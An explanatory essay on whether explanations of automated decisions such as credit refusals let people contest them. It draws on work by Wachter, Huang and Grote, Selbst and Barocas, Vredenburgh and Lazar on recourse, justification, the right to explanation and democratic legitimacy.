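# Do explanations of automated decisions let people contest them? Justification and the limits of feature-importance scores

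## What can be contested in an automated decision?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to decide, entirely or mostly, how an institution treats a person, such as whether a bank lends to her, an employer interviews her, or a welfare office pays her a benefit. Some systems apply rules that officials wrote down. Many now rely on machine learning, in which developers give an algorithm a large set of past cases and it finds statistical patterns linking recorded facts about people to outcomes. The resulting model turns the facts about a new person into a prediction. The affected person (a "decision subject" in much of the literature) is the person the institution decides about, and the decision-maker is the institution that uses the system and answers for its decisions. The decision rule is the general standard that links facts to outcomes, whether somebody wrote it or an algorithm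 learned it from data.

A person whom an automated system turns down may believe that it misjudged her. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. Shortly before it took effect, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that explanations should help a person understand a decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change for a better result next time. They read the regulation as giving little support to any of these aims. They proposed counterfactual explanations, which state what different inputs would have produced a different decision. For example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 might be told that she would have got it on £45,000. A more common technique is the feature-importance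 score, which measures how much one recorded fact about a person contributed to a model's output. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, describe a widely used class of methods that give each such fact a single weight.

Contestation has been a stated aim of explanation ever since, though often without being pursued. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, object that the 2017 paper never worked out when a challenge based on a counterfactual should succeed. An Australian government discussion paper on AI ethics was no more definite in 2019. It proposed that people should be able to challenge "the use or output of the algorithm". Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 of the submissions responding to it and found agreement that contestability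 should protect individuals, but none on what contestability was. Challenging the use of an algorithm is very different from challenging its output, as the example of a refused loan shows.

### One refused application

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a first-time buyer, Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its automated system puts her debt-to-income ratio too high. The figure is wrong, perhaps because a clerk mistyped it, the bank uses a faulty formula, or the record is out of date. To add numbers to their example, suppose the bank's file puts the ratio at 50 percent when the true figure is 30. This is about the simplest kind of error, and it occurs late in the process, since the bank made many choices before anyone looked up Aisha's debts.

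A lender first has to decide what it wants from a credit scoring system. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, point out that the lender might aim to keep defaults down, to make as much profit as possible, or to find good borrowers whom other lenders overlook. Some goals are plainly bad, and one can condemn them without knowing anything about the model. In one of the paper's examples, a predatory lender uses an ordinary prediction of default to find people in underserved communities who will tolerate a higher interest rate.

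A model cannot predict a goal directly, so developers choose a measurable target to stand in for it. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of "creditworthiness", which becomes the probability of missing a loan payment. Depending on how the bank defines a missed payment, a borrower who pays a week late after a hospital stay may count the same as one who never pays again. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) follows a car-finance project in which developers wanted to match buyers with dealers likely to finance them. One version of the task counted buyers as financeable only if their credit score was above 500, which excluded a buyer with a score of 490 even if a dealer would have financed her. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), more data does not fix a bad target, because the model only gets better at predicting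 that target.

People can also contest the past cases from which the model learns. One recurring fault of systems like this one, according to Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), is that training data rarely match the setting where an institution uses the model. A bank that trained its model on loans from years of steady employment could misjudge applicants in a recession. Selbst and Barocas note that traditional credit scorers also tend not to pay for data about people on the margins of society. The result can be unintended discrimination. In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022) explain that such discrimination can come from the training data or from the model itself.

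Developers also choose the features, the recorded facts the model takes as input. Aisha's might include her income, her debts, her years in the same job and her postcode. She could object that one of these should not count at all. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of an applicant refused for living in a neighbourhood where many people default. Or she could accept that her debt-to-income ratio should count but say that the bank has it wrong. She would need different evidence for each objection.

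For the remaining steps Freiesleben and colleagues supply a formula. Let Y be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. Let x stand for her true features and x̃ for the values in the bank's file. Let p(x) be the real probability that someone with features x repays, and p̂ the trained model's estimate of that probability. With a cutoff τ, the bank lends if

p̂(x̃) > τ

and refuses otherwise. If τ is 0.80 and the model gives Aisha 0.74, she gets no mortgage.

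A decision can, in their terms, be wrong in two ways. It is normatively incorrect when it fails to match Y, as when the bank refuses somebody who would have repaid. ("Normatively" refers to the lender's own principles here, not to morality at large.) It is epistemically incorrect when it differs from what p(x) > τ would have given, as when the bank refuses somebody whose features, properly recorded and assessed, put them above the cutoff. A decision can be epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. Suppose the real probability of repayment for a certain group of applicants is 0.75 and the cutoff is 0.80. The bank refuses all of them, and each refusal is epistemically correct, but three in four are normatively incorrect because those applicants would have repaid. They will have a hard time proving it, because a person refused a loan never gets the chance to repay it.

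The formula takes Y as given, so it leaves out any dispute about whether missed payments are the right thing to predict. It does show that the cutoff is a choice. Freiesleben and colleagues call this choice ethical because it sets how many wrong refusals the bank will tolerate to avoid a given number of bad loans. The score also need not decide the outcome. Selbst and Barocas compare a lender that automatically rejects anyone whose predicted likelihood of default exceeds 50 percent with a credit union that sends everyone between 40 and 60 percent to a loan officer. They concede that real credit does not quite work like this. The first lender would reject an applicant at 55 percent, who may still get a loan from the credit union even though it uses the same model. Huang and Grote observe that when a human makes the final decision, the affected person also has to find out how that human used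 the score, because staff can misuse a good prediction or compensate for a bad one.

Each stage gives its own grounds for a challenge:

| Stage | What can go wrong | What a challenge would assert | What the affected person would have to know | What she contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The lender pursues an end that people could reasonably reject, such as high interest from those with few options | "The bank should not use scores for this" | What the bank wants from the system and what it does with the predictions | The rule |
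| Target | The measurable stand-in drifts away from what the lender says it cares about | "One late payment does not make a bad borrower" | Which event or quantity the model predicts, and how the bank defines it | The rule |
| Training data | The past cases are old, one-sided or marked by earlier discrimination | "The model learned from people unlike me" | Whose cases, from which years, who is missing, and how errors fall on different groups | The rule |
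| Choice of features | The model uses a fact that is irrelevant or forbidden, or one that stands in for a forbidden fact | "My postcode should not count" | The full list of features, and whether this one changed her result | The rule; also the decision, if the feature changed it |
| Recorded values | A typing error, a faulty formula, a stale record | "My ratio is 30 percent, not 50" | The values on file and how the bank arrived at them | The decision |
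| Trained model | The learned pattern is unsound, or an equally good model would have given her a different prediction | "A model as accurate as yours would have approved me" | How the model links features to outcomes, how the bank tested it, what the alternatives predicted | Either |
| Score | The estimate misses in her case, though the model does well on average | "The pattern does not fit me, and here is why" | Her score, how uncertain it is, and which facts about her it leaves out | The decision |
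| Cutoff | The bar turns away too many people who would repay | "The bank is too strict" | The cutoff, her distance from it, and the rate of errors on each side | The rule |
| Final decision | Staff follow the score blindly, misread it, or override it without good reason | "Nobody looked at my case" | Whether a person took part, what that person saw, and how much discretion they had | The decision |

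Aisha has some of the evidence herself if she disputes the recorded values or how well the score fits her. She knows what she owes, and she may have a signed contract for a better-paid job that the file doesn't mention. For nearly all other evidence, she depends on the bank or its supplier. Some faults stay hidden even from a person who wins her own case. In *Designing for Contestation*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) take Australian administrative law as their model and ask whether a challenge should reach only the output or also the inputs, the training data, the decision rules and the process that produced the model. They warn that reviewing individual decisions may not reveal a bias built into the system, and that a third-party audit may work better for this.

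### Contesting, recourse and justification

Contesting a decision means demanding that the decision-maker review or reverse it because it was wrong or unfair. Contesting a rule means arguing that the standard applied to everyone should be changed or dropped. If Aisha sends in payslips to show that her ratio is 30 percent, she contests the decision but not the rule. If she argues that banks should not treat student debt like credit-card debt, she contests the rule, and she could keep doing so even after the bank gave her the mortgage.

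Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time, without questioning the rule, as when Aisha pays off a car loan and applies again. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that recourse changes both the decision and the underlying fact (she becomes someone who would repay, and the bank lends), while contesting changes the decision to fit a fact that was already true. Huang and Grote add that recourse presumes cooperation, because the applicant assumes that the decision was correct and the advice is honest. An applicant who contests a decision believes that something went wrong, and the institution may have reason to hide the mistake, since revealing it could damage trust or expose the institution to liability. If the bank refused her by mistake, an applicant who follows recourse advice spends her own money to make up for the bank's error.

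A justification gives reasons why a decision, a rule or the use of a system is right or acceptable. Explaining what caused an output does not by itself justify it. Huang and Grote reserve the word for the use of a model as a whole, across everyone it might affect, and distinguish two kinds. Epistemic justification concerns reliability, which experts establish from the model's track record. Moral justification concerns matters such as fairness and legitimacy, including the question in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* of whether it is fair to deploy such a system at all. Developers and decision-makers therefore have to prove that a model is reliable, but the affected person has to find the error in a decision about her.

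Huang and Grote deliberately define contestability narrowly, as providing information on which the affected person can base a demand that a decision be revoked. "Revoked" here covers review, correction, reconsideration and a rerun of the procedure. They assume that the person is a layperson, who may have expert help, and, for simplicity, that the decision is fully automated. They chose the word "information" rather than "explanation" because information can be useful without explaining the decision. For example, how uncertain the model was about Aisha doesn't explain her refusal, but it could help her case.

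Huang and Grote contrast this with the broader account of Alfrink and colleagues, in which contestability protects people against fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate and unjust decision-making. It does so by keeping human intervention possible, as part of a procedural relationship between the people affected and those who control the system. On that view, contestability includes much of what Huang and Grote classify as justification. They prefer to keep the two separate because the information used to defend applying a model to a whole population may be quite different from the information that one refused applicant can use.

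The narrow definition is more useful for judging explanations because it specifies what a piece of information must let someone do. But it excludes complaints about the goal, the target or the cutoff unless they can support a demand to revoke a particular decision, and it leaves the rest largely to experts and institutions. It also doesn't cleanly separate faults in a rule from faults in a particular decision. Huang and Grote's first ground for revoking a decision is discrimination, and a job applicant who can show that she would have got an interview had she been white has found a fault in how the rule works as well as in the decision about her.

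### How strong the case has to be

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of proof, which differ in how strongly information must support a demand. The triggering standard, which their definition of contestability uses, requires information that shows a serious possibility of error, so that a review should begin. The overturn standard requires enough information to reverse the original decision. What counts as compelling depends on the social practice or legal framework.

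Aisha's payslips, set beside a letter stating that her ratio was too high, easily meet the triggering standard. Whether they meet the higher standard depends on the score the bank gets when it reruns her application with a ratio of 30 percent instead of 50, which she cannot see. A rise from 0.74 to 0.83 would overturn the refusal, but a rise to 0.78 would not, even though the error was real. Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that meets the higher standard, meaning it would oblige a decision-maker to reverse its decision by its own principles. This is partly why they judge common explanation techniques so severely.

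Even good information may not lead to a successful challenge. Huang and Grote call it only a "basis" for a demand because so much depends on legal and other background conditions. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) describes a loan applicant who learns that she was rejected for insufficient credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio. She cannot check the data behind this explanation, test whether a change would have altered the result, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Stewart identifies five points at which a challenge can fail: the person gets no reason, gets one she cannot check, has evidence but nowhere to take it, finds a forum with no criteria for success, or wins but sees nothing corrected. Explanation requirements address the missing reason. The lack of a forum, criteria or a remedy is an institutional failure that no explanation technique can fix.

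### Why a decision rule can be hard to see

Selbst and Barocas distinguish several reasons why people call automated systems "opaque" or "black boxes". A system may be secret, either because affected people do not know it exists or because the decision-maker will not disclose how it works. It may also take specialised knowledge to understand, as source code does. Neither problem is unique to machine learning, since a bank could also keep a handwritten lending manual secret. Selbst and Barocas argue that learned models differ because they can be inscrutable and can be nonintuitive.

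A model is inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can understand them, even with full access. The test is whether a person can work out in her head, at least in part, how inputs become outputs. Four mathematical properties affect how easy this is. In a linear model, each extra point on the debt ratio lowers the score by the same amount. In a monotonic model, the amount can vary, but a higher ratio never raises the score. A continuous model has no sudden jumps, and a model of low dimensionality uses few features. Without these properties, a rising debt ratio might lower Aisha's score until the ratio reached 40 percent, then raise it slightly, then lower it abruptly, and the pattern might be different for applicants under thirty.

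A model can be easy to follow and still be nonintuitive, meaning that no sensible story accounts for the relationship it relies on. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who foresaw marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast. Suppose the bank disclosed that its model marks down applicants who fill in the form in capital letters. Aisha would know the rule and could confirm that the bank had applied it correctly, but she would not know whether it reflected something real about repayment, reflected an accident of the data, or stood in for schooling or national origin. Selbst and Barocas avoid the word "counterintuitive" because the rule does not contradict her expectations; she has no intuition about it either way.

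The remedy for an inscrutable model is an intelligible description of its rules, while the remedy for a nonintuitive one is an account of why the rules are what they are. Selbst and Barocas argue that the laws and technical methods they surveyed dealt almost entirely with inscrutability. A strange rule is not necessarily a bad one. People reject sound patterns because they are unfamiliar and accept false ones that fit what they already believe, and much of the value of machine learning lies in patterns nobody would have guessed. An applicant who objects to such a rule therefore needs something that even a clear description of the finished model does not contain, a record of how the developers arrived at the rule: which target they chose, what data they had, and which alternatives they considered and dropped.

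## Why would a person need an explanation to contest a decision or its rule?

Without an explanation, Aisha could still ask the bank to look again, and a careful clerk might find the wrong debt-to-income ratio. But if the bank replied that its decision stood, she could not tell whether anyone had checked, and she would have nothing to add to her complaint. Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people in Aisha's position have a moral right to an explanation.

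The argument applies to human bureaucracies as much as to algorithms, and it begins with Franz Kafka's *The Trial*. Two officers arrest Josef K. on his thirtieth birthday, but neither they nor their inspector can tell him the charge. He spends a year in the criminal justice system without learning what he has supposedly done or how the proceedings work, and the authorities execute him on the eve of his thirty-first birthday. Vredenburgh traces part of the horror to K.'s punishment seeming both arbitrary and inevitable. He could not have deliberately obeyed rules he did not know, and he cannot prove himself innocent of a charge nobody has named.

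When Washington, D.C., set out to improve its schools in 2009, it introduced IMPACT, a model for rating teachers, and used the ratings to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher whose colleagues had been dismissed, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain. A list of the factors that had lowered each teacher's rating would not have given her that justification unless somebody could also say why those factors were signs of bad teaching.

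### The interest in informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon the idea that a right limits what people or institutions may do at their own discretion, where the limit is a necessary and feasible way of preventing unacceptable results. Such limits burden whoever has to respect them, so anyone proposing a new right has to defend it. The defence of a right to explanation rests on four premises:

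1. People subject to hierarchical institutions that they cannot avoid have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy.
2. Opaque rules and decisions threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. The cost of providing explanations is tolerable.

Vredenburgh uses the term "informed self-advocacy" for a group of abilities that let people put their interests and values to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution. The abilities are representation, or having a say in what the rules are; accountability, or getting decision-makers to answer for mistakes and unfair treatment; and agency, or planning one's own conduct around the rules, such as by spending years gaining the qualifications for a post. These roughly match contesting a rule, contesting a decision, and recourse. They also support one another. Agency depends on accountability, for example,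 because it would be foolish to spend four years qualifying for a profession if a clerical error could keep you out and you couldn't get it corrected.

Hierarchy makes these abilities important for two reasons. First, people higher up can abuse their power to set standards and apply them to others. Second, people lower down may not know the rules, while those at the top know little about the lives their rules affect. Vredenburgh limits the duty to explain to institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, either because the institutions exercise coercive or manipulative power or because they distribute goods that matter to justice. Aisha is free not to borrow, but in a society where most people need credit to buy a home, she would probably have to give up owning one.

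Vredenburgh argues that decisions in such institutions are neither legitimate nor fair unless people can advocate for themselves. Most people accept that a state may punish someone only if he had the chance to avoid punishment by obeying the law. A competition for jobs is unfair if only some candidates know what the employer is looking for. The power and complexity that make self-advocacy important also make it hard to see how institutions work, and automation makes it harder. Some work platforms, for example, automatically remove workers whose ratings fall below a certain level.

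### Which explanations, and why rules

There are three kinds of explanation for someone's conduct. An intentional explanation gives the reasons that moved the person to act. A causal explanation says what brought the conduct about, which may or may not include anyone's reasons. In Vredenburgh's example, Aruna fails to collect a friend from the airport because she is ill. Her illness is a cause, but not a reason she acted on. A normative explanation gives the reasons in favour of what the person did. Suppose a loan officer had made the decision to refuse Aisha himself. The intentional explanation might be that he thought her a bad risk, the causal explanation that a clerk had typed 50 instead of 30, and the normative explanation that the bank declines people with heavy debts because they often fail to repay.

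Vredenburgh starts by asking what information would let people advocate for themselves, rather than from a theory of which kind of explanation is best. She concludes that they need explanations in terms of rules. People cannot give useful views on a rule they do not know. An applicant who does not know which of several permissible criteria a bank uses cannot work toward meeting them. Since holding an institution to account often means showing that it misapplied its own rule, the explanation has to cite the rule.

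Representation requires knowing the reasons for a rule as well as the rule itself. Vredenburgh illustrates this with notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which a United States government agency must notify the public of a proposed rule and invite comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission sought comments on repealing net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all data equally. Vredenburgh imagines the commission asking citizens only whether it should require equal treatment. Many would not have understood the question, and others would not have known which considerations were relevant. In a real notice, the agency also explains why it thinks the change is needed and what authority it has to make it. People can then ask whether those reasons are any good and how the change would affect them.

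A rule-based normative explanation therefore states the rule and the main reasons for it, or the reasons it was right to apply the rule in this case. What political philosophers call a public justification requires more, because it has to offer reasons that every citizen should find reasonable. A bank could satisfy Vredenburgh by giving Aisha reasons she rejects, because she would still know what to argue against. Most technical methods offer less than a rule-based normative explanation. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, complain that current approaches focus on describing how a system works, and call for justifications as well.

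Planning requires causal information. Vredenburgh means generalisations about whole populations, such as what tends to make borrowers repay, and not the causal history of one decision. She distinguishes this from the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. If the bank had a simple written rule, it might tell Aisha the following:

| What Aisha wants to do | What she needs | What the bank might say |
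|---|---|---|
| Have a say in the rule | The rule and the main reasons for it | "We decline anyone whose debts exceed 40 percent of income, because missed payments rise steeply above that level" |
| Hold the bank to account | The rule and why it applies to her | "Your file shows a ratio of 50 percent" |
| Plan her next application | The rule and what generally helps people to meet it | "Borrowers who clear their short-term debts first are more likely to keep up with a mortgage" |

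Vredenburgh adds that explaining what causes good outcomes gives people less reason to game the system. If a university ranking counts recreational facilities as a sign of student welfare, a university can climb it by building a gym without making students any better off. Advice about what improves student welfare would not encourage this, but following it may not improve the university's rank. Aisha could likewise do everything that makes people more likely to repay and still get a low score from a model that relies on other signs. Vredenburgh notes that a scoring system may favour one route to reliable repayment over another. Aisha therefore needs the rule as well as the causal generalisation.

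### Would evidence of wrongdoing be enough?

In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for. Each application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Doctors had diagnosed Behm with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, but no employer had complained about his behaviour since then. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work, alleging that the tests discriminated against his son.

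Nobody had explained the rejections to Behm, but a piece of evidence from a friend was enough for a formal complaint. Vredenburgh treats this as an objection to her own view that people have a right to explanations. Evidence is often easier to produce than an explanation, and outside auditors can collect and publish it. According to the objection, if evidence is enough to hold an employer to account, explanations are unnecessary and there is no right to them.

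She replies that most people in Kyle's position whose fathers are not lawyers would, she thinks, never have complained, because people without expertise often cannot recognize evidence of unfairness. Some employers, for example, use credit scores as a proxy for trustworthiness, although it is doubtful that they are a good one. A rejected applicant who learns that her credit score counted against her probably does not know that the employer took it as a sign of her trustworthiness, let alone that it is a poor one. An applicant who knows the employer's reason can dispute it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) likewise recommends disclosing the proxies and procedures behind automated decisions, partly so that affected people can challenge the basis of mistaken ones.

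The trouble with this reply is that the other Kyles lack a lawyer as well as an explanation. Behm's father had no explanation either, but he managed without one because he knew what a low score on such a test might mean in law. Expert help could therefore serve some of the purposes that Vredenburgh assigns to explanation. Her own description of American discrimination law supports this. Unfair motives are hard to detect in a single case, so the law relies on statistical patterns. Under one rule of thumb, a hiring procedure is suspect if a protected group's success rate is below 80 percent of the most successful group's rate. An employer that hires half of its white applicants and 35 percent of its Black applicants has a ratio of 70 percent, so it has to justify the practice. Statistical evidence starts the process, and the employer has to give a normative explanation later, in its own defence.

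So the Behm case supports the conclusion that once a challenge has begun, someone has to give the reasons for the practice, because otherwise nobody can judge whether the pattern has an innocent cause. It does not show that everyone needs an explanation to begin a challenge. Vredenburgh allows that protection against discrimination may be morally unusual in the labour market, and she does not claim that employers owe an explanation for every rejection.

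Her premise is stronger when a person wants to contest a rule. A citizen who can prove that a benefits agency made 300 errors last year has good evidence that something is wrong, but she does not know what the rule is for, so she cannot propose a better way to achieve its purpose. The premise is also stronger when a person disputes the reasoning in her own case. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, points out that someone may accept all the facts behind a decision and still reject the reasoning based on them. To answer that reasoning, she has to know what it was, and she cannot learn that from the data or from figures on the system's accuracy.

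Like Stewart, Vredenburgh accepts that an explanation achieves little without an appeals process. But people can make little use of that process if they cannot tell whether they have grounds to appeal.

### Can an explanation be both intelligible and affordable?

A false explanation is useless or worse, since people will act on it and get nowhere, and a true one that they cannot understand is no better. Vredenburgh considers the objection that no institution could afford to give explanations that are both true and understandable. A simple account of a complicated decision may omit details that matter, while a full account will help only experts and people rich enough to hire them. A bank could tailor each explanation to what the applicant knows and wants to do, but it would then have to collect a great deal of information about her, document every small step of its decision, and pay staff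 to put the result into words she could use.

In response, Vredenburgh proposes requiring less detail and providing more help. Decision-makers would describe their rules at a high level. She borrows the philosopher Kathleen Creel's notion of functional transparency, which means knowing the general rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. A person can know these rules without understanding the code or tracing what the program did with her own data. If a model is too complex to have readable rules, developers can build a simpler model that has them and check that the two give the same results on new cases. The bank would still use the complex model to make decisions, but would explain them using the simpler model's rules.

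Human organisations already work somewhat like this, since a rulebook explains most of what officials do, though it does not settle every borderline case. Existing law suggests that the burden is bearable. Under British guidance on workplace discipline, for instance, employers should have clear rules and record their reasons. Vredenburgh adds that software can already identify a decision's criteria and their weights cheaply.

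Whether such general descriptions help anyone contest a decision depends on where the error is. Vredenburgh cites Australia's automated welfare debt notices, which people could correct once they knew the general method behind them. A general rule also helps if the mistake is in a recorded value the person can check. If Aisha learns that the bank declines people with ratios above 40 percent and sees that her file wrongly lists 50, she knows to send proof of the correct figure. The rule helps much less if a complex model has combined accurate facts about her in an odd way. Buijsman argues that information about a system as a whole, such as its goals, performance and biases, lets people object to the system but does not equip them to challenge individual decisions. High-level rules contain more than this but have a similar weakness. Suppose the simple rules the bank uses to explain its model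 agree with the model for 95 applicants in 100. The explanation is wrong for the other five, who may well have the best grounds for complaint.

The help would come from free experts and advocates. Vredenburgh argues that it is unreasonable to expect people to study every institution that affects them, because they have other things to do with their lives. Lawyers also have an advantage over plumbers, because they learn to handle rules for a living. When Indiana automated its decisions about who could receive welfare, people received notices refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate". A state senator, Vi Simpson, recalled that people had once been able to call a caseworker and find out which document or signature was missing. After the change, they had nobody to call. A caseworker could have explained the notice, told the claimant how to contest it, and perhaps argued on her behalf.

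Experts would also reduce costs, because most of what they need to know is how the institution works in general. They see many people's cases, so they can notice patterns that no single applicant could. For example, several people in Behm's position might go to the same advocate, who would realise that employers were systematically turning them away. This is a good practical proposal, but the more an expert can achieve with evidence from many cases, the less the affected person's protection depends on receiving an explanation herself. The expert still needs the institution to disclose the rule and its reasons.

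Vredenburgh accepts that any intelligible description of some complex systems will be partly inaccurate, and that a decision-maker could use such a description to create an illusion of understanding. Her response depends on what is at stake. The right to an explanation does not apply to trivial decisions. An institution may not use a system that distributes serious harms, or things to which people are entitled, if those people have no opportunity to learn how to comply with its rules. If the system distributes valuable benefits, vaguer explanations are acceptable, provided that competitors are about equally able to work out what the institution wants. An AI system that answers questions might take the place of some human experts. Where banks use several different scoring models, a person refused under one may succeed under another, so she has less need for a personalised explanation of any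 of them.

Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, think this underestimates the drawbacks of requiring explanations. Unlike *No right to an explanation*, they do not reject the right for most cases, but they argue that informed self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that someone can check it independently. In some settings, nobody can specify the criteria for a good decision in advance, and decision-makers have to discover them as they go. An experienced editor choosing first novels might be an example. Cordasco and Véliz argue that in such settings reliability and verifiability conflict with accuracy, for both people and AI systems, so insisting on full explanations would lead to worse decisions. Where institutions still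 owe such explanations, the grounds are legality, fairness or trust.

Vredenburgh could repeat that the complex model makes the decisions and the simple rules only explain them, so nobody has to give up any accuracy. But then the rules will be a less reliable account of what the model did. The disagreement is about how unreliable an explanation can be before it stops helping the person. A rough description may be enough to support an objection to the rule, but it often won't be enough to support a demand to reverse one decision.

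### Other grounds for owing an explanation

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that anyone making a high-stakes decision about a person owes her consideration, and that using automated systems sometimes violates this duty. Part of the duty concerns evidence, including how accurate the decision-maker's judgments are, whether it ignores available evidence, and whether it relies on morally inadmissible evidence. Another part is practical and concerns the rule by which evidence leads to a decision. Suppose the bank's system cannot read the signed contract for a better-paid job that Aisha attached. If the bank owed her a proper look at that contract, it has wronged her even if she never appeals and even if its general rule about debt is sensible.

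A duty of consideration therefore requires a different explanation. Aisha would need to know which evidence the bank took into account, how it weighed that evidence, and what it left out, because the rule and the reasons for it would not show that the bank had treated her properly. The bank needs the same information, since it can hardly be sure it considered her case properly without knowing what its model responds to. Grant and colleagues conclude that possible violations of this duty weigh heavily against using opaque systems for such decisions. An explanation written afterwards to help Aisha appeal would not remove that objection if nobody had considered the contract.

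A right to explanation can also rest on deliberative agency, a person's capacity to form judgments and plans for her own reasons and to act on them. This capacity requires some knowledge. For example, a patient deciding whether to have an operation has to know what it is for and how likely she is to recover. On this account, it makes no moral difference whether a decision was made mostly by a machine or by a human. If an overworked doctor calls a patient, tells her that she needs heart surgery and hangs up, she is no better able to decide than if a computer had sent the message. Every automated system also has people behind it who can answer for their choices.

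A person has a claim to an explanation only when the missing knowledge matters to beliefs or goals that are important to her, and a person or institution is responsible for providing it. A closed road that makes her late for a meeting does not meet these conditions. When they are met, she is entitled to reasons, and an account of causes is not a substitute. For example, a patient should hear why the doctor recommends surgery and why the doctor relied on an AI reading of the scan. A technical description of the software would not give her those reasons. A man who borrows money by lying about his intention to repay it gets the lender to agree to something other than what is really happening. A patient who consents to surgery without knowing the reasons for it may be in a similar position to the lender.

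This foundation covers people who don't want to contest anything, and it requires that they understand the decision themselves. An advocate could win Aisha's appeal without telling her what had gone wrong. That would satisfy her interest in accountability, but it wouldn't help her decide whether to apply to the same bank again.

The scope of the right to explanation, the subject of Fritz's *On the scope of the right to explanation* (2024), also depends on whether the stakes are counted for each decision or added up across decisions. Vredenburgh treats a single employer's rejection as less serious than the refusal of credit, which is one reason she thinks hiring calls for fewer automatic explanations. But the harm from small decisions can add up. Missing out on one low-paid, easily replaced job would have done Behm little harm, but he was rejected for every job he applied for. He would have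 learned little about this from an explanation of any one rejection. He would have needed the employers' reasons for giving personality tests and for treating a low score as grounds not to hire someone.

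## What must be explained for the use of such a system to be democratically justified?

If the employers who rejected Kyle Behm owed anyone an explanation of their personality tests, they owed it only to the applicants. A government, however, acts in its citizens' name, so they may want to know why it uses an automated system even if the system has never refused them anything. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that they are entitled to know. On this view, institutions that govern by software owe explanations primarily to the whole political community, including the affected person.

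### From power to publicity

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Governing means settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. Software can give this power to very few people. For example, American courts deciding whom to detain before trial use COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. If the head of the company that makes COMPAS told its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness, that one instruction could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions.

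Lazar argues that power is not bad in itself but conflicts, on the face of it, with three democratic values. It exposes people to wrongful interference, which threatens individual liberty. It places some people above others, which threatens relational equality, the ideal of living together as moral equals. And it takes decisions about shared life away from the community, which threatens collective self-determination. Good results can outweigh these objections but cannot remove them. An institution can remove them only if it uses its power for the right ends (substantive justification), in the right way (procedural legitimacy) and with the right to do so (proper authority), and even a wise and kindly dictator meets only the first of these standards.

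Procedural legitimacy consists of limits on how an institution may act. The institution may act only within a defined area, and it must follow clear rules that people can know in advance, treat like cases alike, and let people see and answer the case against them. Someone must also be able to challenge its decisions and, in the end, replace whoever is in charge. Those who govern get their proper authority from democratic authorisation.

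Citizens must also be able to tell whether an institution meets these standards. Lazar imagines a state that uses its power for good ends, but whose citizens cannot find out whether it does so legitimately or with proper authority. Such a state seems, almost by definition, to fall short of both standards. Citizens cannot hold officials to account for breaking limits if they cannot see whether anyone broke them. Lazar also makes the stronger claim that publicity is part of legitimacy as well as a way of enforcing it, because people who cannot tell whether their rulers treat them as equals do not have equal relations with those rulers.

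Authority also depends on publicity. Suppose a town appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them in secret and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. She cannot show that anyone appointed her, so it is hard to see why her order gives you any reason to obey, and the town's attempt to give her authority has failed.

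Lazar's publicity requirement is that reasonably competent members of the community be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. They can do this only if they can learn who makes decisions and how, so the powerful must be able to explain their decisions.

Citizens need to know which rules a system applies, what evidence it uses, whether a small change in the data would have reversed its results, and who made the important choices. They also need to be able to trace its authorisation back to the public. The explanation need not describe the model's inner workings. Lazar's example is online copyright. Governments have left much of the enforcement to platforms, which generally escape liability if they promptly block pirated material. The platforms built software that removes too much, because removing too little could cost them money. In effect,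 they are rewriting copyright law without authorisation. Citizens can understand this without knowing how the software recognises a song.

### Why the duty is owed to the community

Suppose a benefits agency correctly refuses a man's claim, but uses a contractor's software that no minister or legislature approved. The man may have no valid complaint, since the decision was right, but everyone else does, because somebody used public power without the right to do so. Lazar argues from cases like this that the duty to explain is owed first to the community.

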